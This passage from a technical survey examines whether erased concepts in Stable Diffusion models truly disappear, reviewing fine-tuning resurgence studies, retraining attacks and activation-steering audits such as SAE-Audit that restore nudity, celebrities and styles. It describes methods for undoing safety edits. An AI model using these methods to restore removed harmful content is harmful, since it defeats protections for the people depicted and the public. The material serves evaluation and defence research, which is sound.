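With n = 16,384, random noise scores 23,248 on average, with a standard deviation of about 91. The church photograph's score of 23,050 is about two standard deviations below that average, and the shuffled version's 23,890 is about seven above it. The edited model could reproduce both pictures, but the noise required for the shuffled one would practically never occur by chance. This makes the church result more convincing than reproduction alone would be.

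The formula depends only on the sum of the squared values and ignores their arrangement, so a typical score isn't conclusive. A latent that clearly shows the outline of a church would score as typical if someone scaled its values to the right overall size. A stricter check would also test for patterns in the noise, such as neighbouring values that rise and fall together.

The most direct control is to run the same test on something the model can't have learned. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, so a tester could use an unusually shaped toy or car that went on sale later. Suppose learned embeddings produce a recognisable version of the new toy in 40% of images from the base model, and produce churches, the erased concept, in 71% of images from the edited model. The 40% estimates how often embeddings can succeed using only what they learn from the example pictures, so the gap of 31 percentage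 points is better evidence of retention than the full 71%. This control requires no retraining, but the new object has to be about as hard to draw as the erased one. Lu and colleagues report no such control.

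## Testing after further training

People often train open-weight models further for harmless reasons, such as adding a new subject or improving the pictures. If a developer claims that an open-weight model resists attempts to recover a concept, that claim has to hold after such training too. Companies also update their hosted models, and an update may undo an earlier edit without anyone noticing.

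A tester can train the edited model on pictures of the erased concept to see how easily a determined user could bring it back. But the model may be learning the concept again from those pictures. A tester can also train the model on something else and see whether the concept returns anyway. This is called resurgence, and it is much better evidence that the model kept the concept. For example, a model that draws the actor Andrew Garfield after training on portraits of Amy Winehouse must have already held information about his face, whereas a model trained on portraits of Garfield could have learned his face from them.

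### Resurgence after training on other pictures

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of this kind in *Unstable Unlearning*. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, SDD, EraseDiff and SHS. SDD and EraseDiff train the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. SHS, like SalUn, finds the weights that matter most for the concept and retrains them. They used the methods to erase 100 celebrities at once, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), or four kinds of unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment).

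They then trained each edited model for 1,000 steps on pictures that did not contain the erased concepts. For celebrities, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. For objects, they used 40 pictures of things like trout, bees and roses. For Iron Man, they used pictures of nine other characters, including Gandalf and SpongeBob. For unsafe content, they used I2P prompts that had never produced a flagged image. The table gives the recovery rate (in per cent) before and after this training.

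| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | no usable images |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
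| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are the most convincing. A face classifier recognised the erased people in 14.4% of images after ESD, and in 95.0% after the model was then trained on pictures of ten other people. Those pictures couldn't have taught the model the faces of a hundred others. The unedited text encoder may still associate a name with, say, a blonde actress, but a classifier needs more than that to identify her. The denoiser must have kept most of what it needed to draw these faces.

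Some of the other high figures show failed erasure rather than resurgence. SalUn's model still drew the erased objects in 83.1% of images before any further training. The unsafe-content test used only prompts that had produced flagged images at least 70% of the time, so UCE's starting rate of 64.9% means it had removed very little. Its rate hardly rose afterwards because there was little erasure to undo. ESD, EraseDiff and SHS suppressed some unsafe content at first, but all three ended at 84% to 88%, probably close to the base model's rate.

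Most of the "unrelated" training pictures show the same kind of subject as the erased concept. The celebrity portraits may have taught the ESD model to produce a face when given a famous name, which could have brought back the erased celebrities. Training on landscapes might cause less resurgence. But the erased objects still came back almost completely with ESD and EraseDiff, even though trout and roses have little in common with automobiles.

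Very little further training can bring back an erased concept. After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps on only 50 pictures, and the celebrities reappeared in 16% of images. With 250 pictures, the rate reached 12% after 20 steps. For comparison, in a larger task where MACE erased 100 celebrities, the rate before further training was 4.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably last longer than 20 steps.

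They also varied the erasure itself. The more concepts they erased with ESD, the more sharply those concepts returned, but the number made no clear difference for the other six methods. Extending ESD from the cross-attention layers to all the weights reduced resurgence only slightly, so editing the layers that draw a concept does not necessarily make its erasure last.

Only ESD, SDD and UCE were tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1. ESD's rate rose from 29.1% to 92.9% for celebrities and from 15.5% to 78.0% for unsafe content, so the problem isn't limited to version 1.4. However, Iron Man did not return after ESD.

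Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a further danger, incidental resurgence. For example, after they erased automobiles with MACE and trained the model further, the model produced an automobile when the prompt asked for an airplane. Such cases were rare. The highest average rate for any method was 0.77% of 2,000 prompts, or about 15 images. They counted images where an erased object appeared only after the further training but did not subtract images where one appeared only before it, so some of these cases could be ordinary variation or classifier errors.

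### Why UCE resists this test

Learned embeddings recovered erased concepts best from models edited with UCE, yet these models show almost no resurgence after further training. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw some only when they trained all of the model's weights; training a small LoRA add-on had no effect. They suggest that UCE is stable because it maps the target concept directly to a broader term, such as "a celebrity", and changes only cross-attention.

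A related explanation comes from UCE's formula, which changes the model's response to particular directions in the embedding space. Training on other people's names may barely affect those directions. ESD's edit is less tied to individual names, so training on other names can undo more of it. If this is right, UCE passes the test because its edit is narrow. The layers that draw faces are still identical to the base model's, so the fact that the faces don't return is not evidence that the model has lost them.

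Suriyakumar and colleagues also give a mathematical account of resurgence, using a model whose denoiser is a single matrix W. Let C be the directions in the latent that belong to the erased concept, and suppose that erasure has left W with no output along C. They derive a lower limit on the gradient, the signal by which further training changes the weights, along those directions:

‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α) · √γ

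P_C keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along C, 1 − α is the share of noise in the latent, and γ measures how much C overlaps with the directions in which training on the new pictures moves the weights. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

The limit doesn't establish that. The paper defines γ as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is zero unless the erased concept fills every direction of the latent space, so the limit normally guarantees only that the gradient is at least zero. The gradient calculated directly from the paper's equations is −2√(1 − α) · P_C, whatever the training pictures show. This is because the erased matrix doesn't estimate noise along C, but all noisy pictures contain noise there, so any training will correct the omission. The same would happen to a matrix that had never learned the concept, so the calculation can't explain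 how a particular face comes back.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies the same question experimentally, in networks that had learned logical clauses instead of pictures. Unrelated training might revive an erased clause because the edit was so shallow that almost any disturbance would undo it, or because the training moves the weights back toward their values before the erasure. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared how the weights changed during erasure and during later training. The weights consistently moved along the same line in both, which random drift would not explain well. A large image model may not behave the same way, but a developer could make this comparison on one, since it needs only the weights from before erasure, after erasure and after the later training.

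### Resurgence after a series of related concepts

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, report that erased concepts return even when the model is trained further on general or unrelated prompts. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten concepts: a golf ball, a dog, Pikachu, three styles, three celebrities and nudity. They did not test every method on every concept.

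For each erased concept, they asked GPT-4o for ten other concepts of decreasing similarity. The list for "golf ball" runs from golf clubs and golf tees, through tennis balls and frisbees, to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They trained the edited model on each of these in turn, with 50 pictures per concept and eight passes through each set. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that showed a golf ball.

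Generating the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3, rather than the base model, is a useful precaution because training on them is less likely to pull the edited weights back towards the base model's in some general way. Suriyakumar and colleagues also generated their celebrity pictures but don't name the model they used. If it was the base model, training on its pictures might have had this effect.

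The figures in the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* show, in per cent, how often a classifier found the concept before training and after all ten rounds. SPM is the adapter method from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*. A dash means there is no result for that combination.

| Method | Golf ball (base model: 98) | Nudity (base model: 95) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 24 → 73 |
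| SalUn | 0 → 46 | – |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 16 → 70 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | – |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 61 |
| SPM | 29 → 53 | 72 → 73 |
| Concept Ablation | 63 → 96 | – |
| Selective Amnesia | – | 64 → 94 |

The golf ball results broadly agree with the earlier study. ESD and SalUn lose much of their effect, and UCE loses little. But UCE does worse here on Brad Pitt, whose rate rose from 4% to 24%, than it did on the 100 celebrities in the earlier study, whose average rate stayed below 1%. The two teams used different classifiers and training, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

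With Receler and MACE, nudity came back far more strongly than golf balls did, but George and colleagues don't count either case as a revival. Their rule requires the classifier to find the concept in more than 30% of images and the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, to be within 0.02 of the base model's. This required a CLIP score of 0.30, but Receler reached 0.28 and MACE 0.23. The rule is a poor one for nudity because the test used 20 prompts from I2P, where the wording is often innocent, so an image can show nudity and match its prompt badly. Counting only revivals would miss a rise in nudity from 0% to 61%.

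The evidence of retained knowledge is weaker for nudity than for golf balls, because pictures of concepts related to nudity may show a lot of bare skin even after screening. The Van Gogh test has a similar weakness, because its training pictures included Impressionism, Expressionism and "vivid and expressive landscape". A model could relearn much of Van Gogh's style from such pictures, and a classifier could also mistake them for his work.

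It is unclear which pictures did the most to revive each concept. After four rounds of further training, ESD's model already drew golf balls in 34% of images. But the supplement is inconsistent about the order of the rounds, sometimes putting the concepts most similar to the erased one first and sometimes the least similar, so those four rounds could have covered either golf clubs or piano keyboards.

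### Training on the erased concept itself

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang deliberately tried to bring erased concepts back. The first version of their paper tests two erasure methods, ESD and UCE, on ten objects and five artistic styles. The abstract of a later version mentions six methods, but the results below are for these two.

They retrained the edited models in two ways. One uses DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a small set of example pictures. The other reverses ESD's training objective so that it strengthens the concept, and uses no example pictures. The table shows how accurately an image classifier recognised the ten objects on average, compared with 74.9% for the unedited model.

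| Erasure method | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

(Liu and Zhang's text gives 59.03% for the last figure, but the ten individual results average 48.8%.)

These results are strong evidence that the edited models do not resist retraining. Liu and Zhang report that each attempt took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. However, they timed only attempts involving the cassette player, which the unedited model draws recognisably just 6.75% of the time, so the timing is weak evidence about objects it draws well.

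The results give less clear evidence about retained knowledge. Liu and Zhang conclude that the internal representations of erased concepts remain "largely intact", because a small adjustment restores them. But people use DreamBooth to teach models things they have never seen. Some results also depend heavily on the training itself. After erasure with UCE, the model still drew golf balls in 68.5% of images, and DreamBooth training on golf balls reduced this to 15.0%.

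The results for styles raise a similar doubt. Liu and Zhang used CLIP to score how well images matched a description of the style. In the ESD tests, the average score was 0.22 for the unedited model and 0.67 after ESD and DreamBooth. For Caravaggio, the score was 0.23 before any edit and 0.97 after both. If these scores are right, the example pictures must have contributed, because a model can't recover more of a style than it originally had. But the scores may be wrong, because the unedited model in George and colleagues' tests scored only 0.31 to 0.35 on prompts it followed well, which makes 0.97 implausible for the same kind of measurement.

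Reversed ESD could be better evidence, since it uses no pictures. Its training target combines several noise estimates, which could come from either the edited model or the base model. If they come from the edited model, so does the knowledge that restores the object, and a rise from 0.5% to 76.7% is strong evidence of retention. If they come from the base model, the edited model is copying a model that can draw churches, and even a model that had never seen a church could learn that way. Liu and Zhang's notation suggests the base model, but their discussion refers to signals "within the erased models", so the result is hard to interpret without knowing which model they used.

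Their argument also relies on the weights staying close to their original values, because they define genuine removal in terms of small changes. They didn't measure how far the weights moved, either from the base model to the edited one or from the edited model to the retrained one. A short training run suggests that the weights changed little but doesn't prove it.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports a similar test of six erasure methods on Van Gogh's style. The researchers kept each edited model's weights fixed and trained a small LoRA add-on on pictures of the style made by the base model. After 100 training steps, each using one picture, the style appeared in 81.5% to 98.5% of images for ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune, a pruning method. For CeFlune, the paper's own method, the style appeared in 1% of images before training,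 93.5% after 50 steps and 100% after 100. The paper presents this as a possible advantage, because a developer may later want the concept back.

The add-on contains everything that changed, so anyone with the same edited model could restore the style from a small shared file. But the test doesn't show whether the model had kept the style or learned it again, because the further training used up to 100 pictures in Van Gogh's style. Ren and colleagues' model, which was trained on almost no art, needed fewer pictures to learn a painter's style.

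### Comparing relearning with first learning

None of these studies of image generators compared relearning a concept with learning it for the first time. A tester could do this by taking one model edited to remove the concept and another that never had it, then training both on the same number of pictures. If the edited model draws the concept in half its images after 20 training steps and the other needs 400, the edited model has kept something that helps it relearn the concept. If both need about 400, the training pictures probably explain the recovery, however quick it looks.

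In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui et al. (2025) ran such a comparison on image classifiers. They made the classifiers forget particular training examples, then trained them further on only the remaining data. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100% across a wide variety of unlearning methods, while a classifier retrained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%. Both learned from the same remaining data, so the difference must come from what the unlearned classifiers had kept.

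*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a study of classifiers, suggests how this can happen. Many unlearning methods seem to succeed because the final layer, which makes the decision, no longer matches the features from the earlier layers. Those features remain informative, so simple fine-tuning can restore the match. A text-to-image model has no such final decision, but an edit that breaks the link between a name and the layers that draw its subject would be just as easy to repair.

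For Stable Diffusion 1.4, a tester could again use something newer than the model, such as an actor who became famous after 2022. The tester would compare how many training steps the unedited model needs to learn the new face with how many the edited model needs to relearn an erased one.

Tests of resurgence need such a control less when the concept is a particular face, because a model that has never seen an actor is very unlikely to draw him recognisably after training on other people. But a model might piece together violence or nudity from related material, so tests of those concepts need a control even when the further training is supposedly unrelated.

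### Defences against retraining

Adversarial training seems to help, at least against short runs of further training. In the Van Gogh test, AdvUnlearn's recovery rate rose from 8% to 27.5% after 100 steps, far less than any other method's. But AdvUnlearn's main version edits the text encoder, while this test added weights only to the denoiser. If the researchers used that version, the denoiser never lost the style, and someone could restore it without any training by putting the original encoder back. Receler also uses adversarial training, and its results varied by concept. After George and colleagues' ten rounds, golf balls returned in 4% of images, dogs in 22% and nudity in 61%.

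Siddiqui and his co-authors found that the classifiers more resistant to relearning had weights further from the original model's. They added a term to the unlearning objective that pushes the weights away from their original values, and report that this improves resistance. The finding gives some support to Liu and Zhang's concern about edits that leave the weights nearly unchanged. However, it comes from classifiers that forgot individual examples, and distance alone can't guarantee removal, because an edit could move many weights that have nothing to do with the concept.

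Meta-unlearning is meant to prepare the model for retraining more directly. While erasing the concept, the developer simulates further training, checks whether the concept would return, and adjusts the weights to make that less likely. Resilient safety tuning applies the same idea to ordinary fine-tuning, which might undo safety measures by accident. Both approaches depend on the simulated training resembling what users will do, so a model prepared for a short run on portraits may still fail after a long run on something else.

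Anyone claiming that a defence survives retraining should therefore report which pictures the tester used, how many steps the training ran for and which weights were trained. AdvUnlearn's 27.5% comes from training added denoiser weights on Van Gogh for 100 steps, and doesn't show what would happen after the 1,000 steps that Suriyakumar and colleagues used. A reasonable target is for restoring the concept to take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A stricter target would require making the model worse at learning the concept than one that had never seen it.

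## Testing the model's internal activations

A tester can change the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it generates an image, while leaving the weights and prompt alone. This avoids a problem with retraining, which changes the weights, so a concept that returns afterwards may have come from the new training. Suppose the edited model responds to "a cat on a sofa" with an empty sofa, but a small change to the activations makes the cat reappear. The model can then still draw a cat, even though the prompt alone no longer produces one. These tests are white-box, and most also need the base model to show what the activations were before the edit.

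### Reading a concept, weakening it and bringing it back

Sparse autoencoders, which SAeUron and SAEmnesia use to suppress concepts, can also help a tester compare two models. They break the activations for each image patch into features, some of which respond mainly to one concept, such as cats.

The comparison needs one shared set of features. Autoencoders trained separately on the base and edited models would probably divide up the activations differently, so feature 500 in one would not correspond to feature 500 in the other. Shi and colleagues therefore train their autoencoders only on the base model, freeze them, and pass both models' activations through them. Because the features come from the base model, this method could miss anything that the edited model represents in a new way.

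A comparison like this can support three claims about a feature, and a tester has to establish each one separately. The feature is readable if its activity shows whether the concept is present. It has weakened if it responds less to the concept after the edit. It is causal if changing it brings the concept back.

Shi and colleagues measured readability by how well a feature distinguishes prompts for a concept from matching prompts without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features they selected averaged 0.75 in the base model and 0.55 in the edited ones. But they deliberately chose features whose response had weakened, so the 0.55 average doesn't show that the edited models had lost every readable sign of the concept.

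Weakening is also easy to misread. If the edited model is drawing an empty sofa, its cat features will be weak simply because there is no cat in the picture. To check for this, Shi and colleagues gave the base model and a UCE-edited model the same half-finished pictures and the same prompts. The cat features were still much weaker in the edited model, so the edit had changed how the model responds to the same input. However, only two to four of the ten most weakened features in each block had also been in the top ten in the earlier measurement, so which features an edit appears to weaken depends heavily on how the tester measures them.

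A readable feature may also be useless for bringing a concept back. Shi and colleagues chose cat features in several ways and used each set to push the UCE-edited model by the same amount. The features that distinguished cats from dogs most reliably in the base model restored a cat in 1 of 48 images. Reliable features whose response had weakened after the edit restored a cat in 8, and reliable features that had kept their response restored it in none. Features chosen by SAeUron's score, which doesn't take the edit into account, did best, restoring a cat in 21. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a similar result in language models, where features that respond to a concept in the input are relatively poor at making the model write about it.

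### Detecting with features and steering with them

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) kept the detection step of two erasure methods, SAeUron and SAEmnesia, but replaced the steering step. Both methods find the patches where a concept's features are active, then push those features to negative values. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues instead overwrote the activations of each detected patch and its neighbours with activations copied from elsewhere in the same picture, where the features were inactive.

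Using SAeUron's and SAEmnesia's features only for detection, without steering, produced much cleaner images. A vision-language model found artifacts such as grey blobs in 2% of images with no erasure. With the change to detection only, the artifact rate fell from 57% to 16.3% for SAeUron and from 49.8% to 15.5% for SAEmnesia. The erased object was absent almost as often as before (85.4% of the time instead of 87.2% for SAeUron, and 91.4% instead of 94.7% for SAEmnesia), so most of the damage had come from the steering.

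The automated judge, a vision-language model, seems to have undercounted the artifacts in SAEmnesia's images. It found them in 39.5% of the images, while 18 people reviewing a sample of 150 images found them in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's. People found artifacts in 10% of the images made with copied patches.

Cassano and colleagues trace the damage to activations that the denoiser never normally produces. At a typical push strength, about 28% of the values in both methods fell outside their usual range, and later layers had never learned to handle such values. A tester who pushes activations too hard to bring a concept back may ruin the picture in the same way. Failure to recover the concept would then be weak evidence about what the model had kept.

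Detection can also miss information about a concept. When Cassano and colleagues overwrote only the patches that SAeUron's features had marked, the object disappeared just 49.1% of the time. The surrounding patches still contained enough information about the object for the model to draw it. An inactive cat feature is therefore weak evidence that a patch contains no information about cats.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

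To learn whether an edit left a concept usable, a tester has to restore the missing activity in the model and see how its output changes. Jang and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers this way, including the retraining from a pretrained model described earlier. They first confirmed that the original classifier used the features they had identified. Switching off 20 bird features lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes.

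Jang and colleagues then showed each unlearned classifier a picture from the forgotten class and moved its features towards the original classifier's values for the same picture. The forgotten class was birds in one data set and petrol pumps in the other. In each, when the features were changed at the most favourable of three layers, the classifiers from eight of the 12 unlearning methods recognised more than 80% of the forgotten class. They conclude that most methods only suppress a class.

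As noted earlier, the amplified insertion may supply part of the answer in this test. This doubt is serious because the original classifier had already recognised the bird in the same picture. Jang and colleagues also report no control with random features, so they can't rule out that another disturbance of the same size would have produced the same answer. This is a concern for the retrained classifier, which may have output "bird" only because the amplified activations looked unlike the nine classes it had learned.

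EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers, was the only method that resisted completely. Accuracy on the forgotten class stayed at 0% wherever Jang and colleagues inserted the features. They interpret this as effective deletion, but if the reset layers come after the point of insertion, the result shows only that those layers no longer turn bird features into the answer "bird". The features could still be present earlier in the network.

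Jang and colleagues caution that finding a feature with this tool doesn't prove that the network learned anything, because other researchers have extracted features from networks with random weights.

### How SAE-Audit works

Shi and colleagues built SAE-Audit to test text-to-image models. It supplies less information and has a random control. They applied it to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4: four objects (cat, bicycle, truck and fire hydrant), four painters' styles (Van Gogh, Monet, Seurat and Kirchner), four copyrighted characters and logos (Pikachu, the ASICS logo, a Stormtrooper and Spider-Man), and nudity. The six erasure methods were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE and two newer ones, SPEED and SDErasure. All except ESD-u changed only cross-attention in this study. ESD again had only 200 training steps.

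Each concept had 20 pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with a dog. The pairs covered five kinds of scene, and each pair was run with ten seeds. Three kinds of scene were used to build the test, one to set its strength, and one to measure the result. An image counted only if the base model drew the concept from the prompt that named it but not from the matching prompt, and the edited model no longer drew it.

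That condition ruled out 11 of the 78 combinations of concept and method, mostly because the erasure had failed outright. Seven of the 11 used SPEED and three used SDErasure, including nudity. Across all combinations, the edited model still drew the concept in 21% of candidate cases. The recovery rates below therefore leave out the least successful erasures.

For the 67 remaining combinations, Shi and colleagues looked for features that had responded strongly to the concept in the base model and weakly after the edit. Their score for a feature is

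score = A × (1 − R)

A is the average difference in the feature's activity between the two prompts in the base model, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. R is the fraction of the average difference that remains after the edit. Suppose a feature's activity is on average 2.0 higher for "cat" than for "dog" in the base model, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, and the average difference in the edited model is only 0.4. Then A is 4, R is 0.2, and the score is 3.2. Because the score depends on the difference between the prompts, a feature that is equally active for cats and dogs in the edited model counts as fully weakened, even if it is still very active.

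They took the 30 best features, ten in each of three blocks, and combined the base model's differences on them into a direction d. While the edited model draws, the test changes each activation h in those blocks to

h + s × d

where s is the strength. The direction is the same for every patch, every step and every prompt. Because the test adds to the existing activations instead of rebuilding them from features, it disturbs them less than SAeUron's steering does. In an earlier set of runs, about 0.4% of values left their normal range, compared with 0.2% in the edited models without the push. Shi and colleagues note that values can each be in range and still form an unnatural combination.

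The matched random control assigns the same values to other, randomly chosen features and uses the same strength. A combination counts as recovered if a detector finds the concept in at least 20 percentage points more images with the direction than with the random control, and the difference is statistically significant. Each combination has 16 to 40 test images, so the required difference can be as small as four images.

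### What came back

Shi and colleagues ran everything twice, using a different rule each time to choose the three blocks. The consistency rule picks blocks where the base model's response to the concept varies least from image to image, relative to its size. The size rule picks blocks where the response is largest relative to the block's normal activity. The rates in the last two columns are averages over the combinations.

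| Concepts | Combinations tested | Recovered: consistency rule | Recovered: size rule | Recovered: either rule | Recovery rate, size rule | Random control, size rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 | 68% | 4% |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 66% | 5% |
| Styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 24% | 1% |
| Copyrighted content | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 17% | 1% |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 | 40% | 2% |

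Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 combinations, and styles and copyrighted content in 14 of 39. The direction restored far more than the random control did, so the choice of features clearly matters. A direction built for the wrong concept, such as a truck direction used to restore cats, also did little, averaging 4%.

The low rates for styles are weak evidence that the edits removed them. When Shi and colleagues added the average difference in activations between the two prompts instead of using selected features, the rate for styles rose from 24% to 37%, although the overall average fell from 40% to 20%. This simpler method restored some of the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the selected features had mostly failed to restore.

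With ESD-u, which leaves cross-attention alone, nothing came back under the consistency rule, while bicycles, trucks, Seurat's style, Stormtroopers and nudity all came back under the size rule. Their return fits the finding from retraining that an edit to the layers that draw a concept may still not last. But changing the rule also meant training new autoencoders and choosing new features, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference.

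### What the detectors counted

The bicycle results show why a recovery needs further checking. Under the size rule, the detector found a bicycle in every test image for all five methods. The prompts asked for a person with a bicycle, and before the push, the person appeared in at least 99% of images from both the base model and the edited models. After the push, a person appeared in 1%, because bicycle frames filled the picture and crowded out everything else.

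Shi and colleagues checked for this by measuring whether the new image still resembled the edited model's image of the same scene. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 passed. The check compares whole images, so it doesn't show whether the concept itself is right.

Seurat's style passes the test easily, for example, but all five recovered styles are Seurat's and the recovery is doubtful. The detector had to choose from a list of artists and a few general labels. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", the share of images it labelled as Seurat fell from 94% to 19% after erasure with ESD-x and from 78% to 22% after erasure with UCE. The share fell much less, or not at all, for the base model's own Seurat images. The push had apparently restored a surface of coloured dots more than Seurat's way of composing a picture.

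Images just below the detector's threshold had similar problems. Some showed cat fur with no cat, or a plain grey suit with a gloved hand in Spider-Man's pose. These fragments are evidence that the model responds to the direction, but they are far from the complete concept the developer tried to erase.

### Fresh scenes, human raters and a newer model

Test results also influenced the design of SAE-Audit, which is why Shi and colleagues call the 67 combinations exploratory. They switched from averages to medians to compute the direction because medians did slightly better on the scenes set aside for tuning, then switched back after medians did worse on the test images. They ran the full set of tests under the size rule after seeing results from the same scenes under the consistency rule. They also changed the entry threshold for Kirchner's style after seeing how many of his images would qualify.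 The total of 40 also uses the better of two attempts for each combination, which favors a higher count.

Shi and colleagues then ran a cleaner test on one combination, cats after UCE. They rebuilt the test from public weights because the original files were no longer available, and fixed every choice before generating images of six new kinds of scene. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the direction and in none with the random control. This difference of 14.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is below the 20 points that the original criterion required. In the main tests, the same combination had reached 68% under one rule and 76% under the other.

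Part of the drop comes from how the images were chosen. The main tests used only images where the detector had found a cat in the base model's version. The fresh test kept all 48, and the detector found a cat in only 21 of the base model's versions. The direction recovered about a third of that number, still a much smaller share than in the main tests.

Three people judged 20 images from each version of the model and recognised cats more often than the detector did. They found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of the 20 images made with the direction, 1 of 20 with the random control, and 16 of 20 from the base model. They recognised a cat in 18 of the base model's 20 images, whereas the detector had found one in fewer than half of the base model's 48. If the two samples are comparable, the detector misses many cats, and its count of 7 in 48 is too low. These ratings are the best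 evidence that SAE-Audit can restore a whole object, but they cover only one concept and one erasure method.

The evidence from a newer model is much weaker. Shi and colleagues erased a dog breed, the English springer, from FLUX.1-schnell with a method called Double Projections. The detector found the breed in 26 of 48 images from the base model, 6 from the edited model, 8 with the random control and 11 with the direction. Chance could easily produce the gap of three images between the last two. Both the direction and the random control raised the average detector score, the direction slightly more. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to current models.

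### Where the returning cat comes from

Even a convincing recovery doesn't show how much of the concept the edited model had kept, because the direction came from the base model. In an early version of the test, Shi and colleagues added the cat direction to a model edited with ESD-x and prompted it for dogs. A cat detector responded to 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 with the random control, and only half of the images made with the cat direction still showed a recognisable dog. So the direction itself acts as a request for a cat, even when the prompt is for something else.

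The autoencoder can itself add information to the activations. In another early version, Shi and colleagues passed a UCE-edited model's activations through autoencoders without adding any direction. This alone raised the recovery rate for cats by 16 to 34 percentage points. The autoencoders had been trained only on the base model, so their reconstructions were probably closer to the base model's activations. The final version of SAE-Audit avoids this by keeping the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Any test that replaces activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction should also measure recovery with no direction added.

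Some of the knowledge is probably in the edited model itself. The direction is identical in every patch, so it can't specify where the ears go or how many legs to draw. It could produce a fur texture on its own, but when raters see a complete cat in the right place, the arrangement must have come from elsewhere, most likely from layers that still encode a cat's anatomy. This would be expected after UCE, which doesn't change those layers.

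The argument isn't conclusive, because a model trained on dogs and foxes but not cats might still produce something like a cat if the direction added the right fur and face. Comparing the model with one that never had the concept is unusually hard here, because separately trained models arrange their activations differently, so a direction taken from one probably wouldn't represent the same thing in the other.

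A direction computed from the edited model alone would be better evidence, because nothing would come from the base model. Shi and colleagues came closest to this when they used features whose response had survived the edit, but they still took the values from the base model. Under the consistency rule, these features restored concepts in 4% of images on average, compared with 22% for the weakened features. Most of the recoveries therefore depended on the base model's values for features that the edit had weakened, and the surviving features were of little use for bringing concepts back, at least when pushed in this way.

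## What the benchmarks and surveys cover

An evaluator who can't run all of these tests may look up a published benchmark instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of concepts, prompts and detectors that researchers have used to test several erasure methods. Its scores apply to those concepts and prompts, so the evaluator needs to know what they were and which kinds of test the benchmark leaves out.

### What each benchmark measures

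Artistic styles were an early problem because classifiers could not recognise them reliably in generated images. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. It correctly identified the style of 85.4% of the real test images, but only 56.7% of images from a version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained on the same collection. Either the classifier or the image model could have caused the lower accuracy, and that uncertainty is too great for a test of erasure.

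UnlearnCanvas has its own dataset, made from 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object. A commercial service redrew every photograph in 60 styles, which gives 24,000 pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on these before anything was erased, and a new classifier then recognised the style in 98% of the model's images. After one style is erased, the benchmark checks the other 59 styles and all 20 objects, so it shows whether removing Van Gogh's style also damages the model's images of horses. None of the nine erasure methods was best on every measure. UnlearnCanvas is a good way to compare methods, but it is little use for a model that a developer has already edited, because that model never learned these 60 styles in this form.

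In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose concepts that someone might want to erase: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of harmful content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). They left out everyday objects such as cars, which they considered too general to be realistic targets. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each concept, including one for Pikachu in a knight's armour.

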